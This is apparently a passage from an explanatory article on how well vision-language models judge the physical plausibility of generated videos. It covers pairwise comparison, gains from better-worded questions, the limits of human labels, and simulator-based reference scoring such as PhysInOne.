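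Asking a model to compare two videos avoids the problem of choosing a mark, but even the best of the 16 models was right only 59% of the time. The models did best when one video was real and the other generated. They did worse on pairs of generated videos, most of which were no more than two marks apart. When both videos were real, the models tended to pick a winner instead of judging them equally plausible. A developer who uses comparisons should therefore test whether the judge can recognise a tie.

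### How much a better question can fix

In *PhysicsLENS*, the targeted question raised the average AUC on observable videos from 0.53 to 0.64, which closes about 22% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.75, which closes 44% of the gap. Judging roughly from these results, the question's wording explains a substantial part of the failure, but less than half of it even for the judge that gained the most.

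Poor perception explains only part of the remainder. Some faults fall between the sampled frames, and some of the human ratings may be wrong. Only one person rated each video, so nobody knows what AUC a perfect judge would reach against these labels.

Still, how well the judges perceive the video, or use what they perceive, probably accounts for much of the remainder. In *PhysVista*, GPT-6 Sol's marks agreed with the reference far better than GPT-5.2's on the same questions. GPT-6 Sol was also much better at putting four shuffled frames in order (83% compared with 41%). Claude Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 4.6 in both respects. Milkey and colleagues tested their targeted question only on models with downloadable weights, so its usefulness may differ for the strongest current judges.

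### Visible faults and measured physics

All these human labels record whether people can see a fault. Suppose a ball in a generated video falls with an acceleration of 8 m/s² instead of 9.8. If it falls from a 75 cm table, it lands after 0.43 seconds instead of 0.39, a difference of about one frame at 24 frames per second. Hardly any viewer would notice, but a program that tracked the ball could measure the error if it knew the frame rate and the height of the table.

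A reference video can replace some of this human judgment. *PhysInOne* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a physics simulator to produce the reference. A video generator receives the opening of a simulated video, plus a description of the scene if it accepts text, and a program compares its continuation with the simulator's. The program uses a Fourier transform to break each video into patterns of different frequencies, then compares the energy in those patterns. This measures how similar the motion is without requiring every pixel to match.

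Training the generator Wan2.2 on simulated videos raised its motion score from 2.04 to 2.98 and its human rating from 2.26 to 5.95. Across all ten generator versions in the results, the rank correlation between the two measures is only about 0.52, though Zhou and colleagues describe them as highly correlated. Stable Video Diffusion had the highest human rating, 6.09, but a middling motion score of 2.75. CogVideoX had a slightly better motion score, 2.88, but a human rating of only 2.98.

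Comparing a video with a reference can reveal motion that looks natural but is wrong for the scene. But a difference from the reference doesn't prove that the video breaks a physical law. If the description leaves out how bouncy a ball is, the simulation still needs a value, and a generator may lose points for showing a different but possible bounce. A recording of a real experiment avoids simulator errors but also shows only one possible outcome. An evaluator could instead run the simulation with a range of plausible values and reject only the videos that match none of the results.
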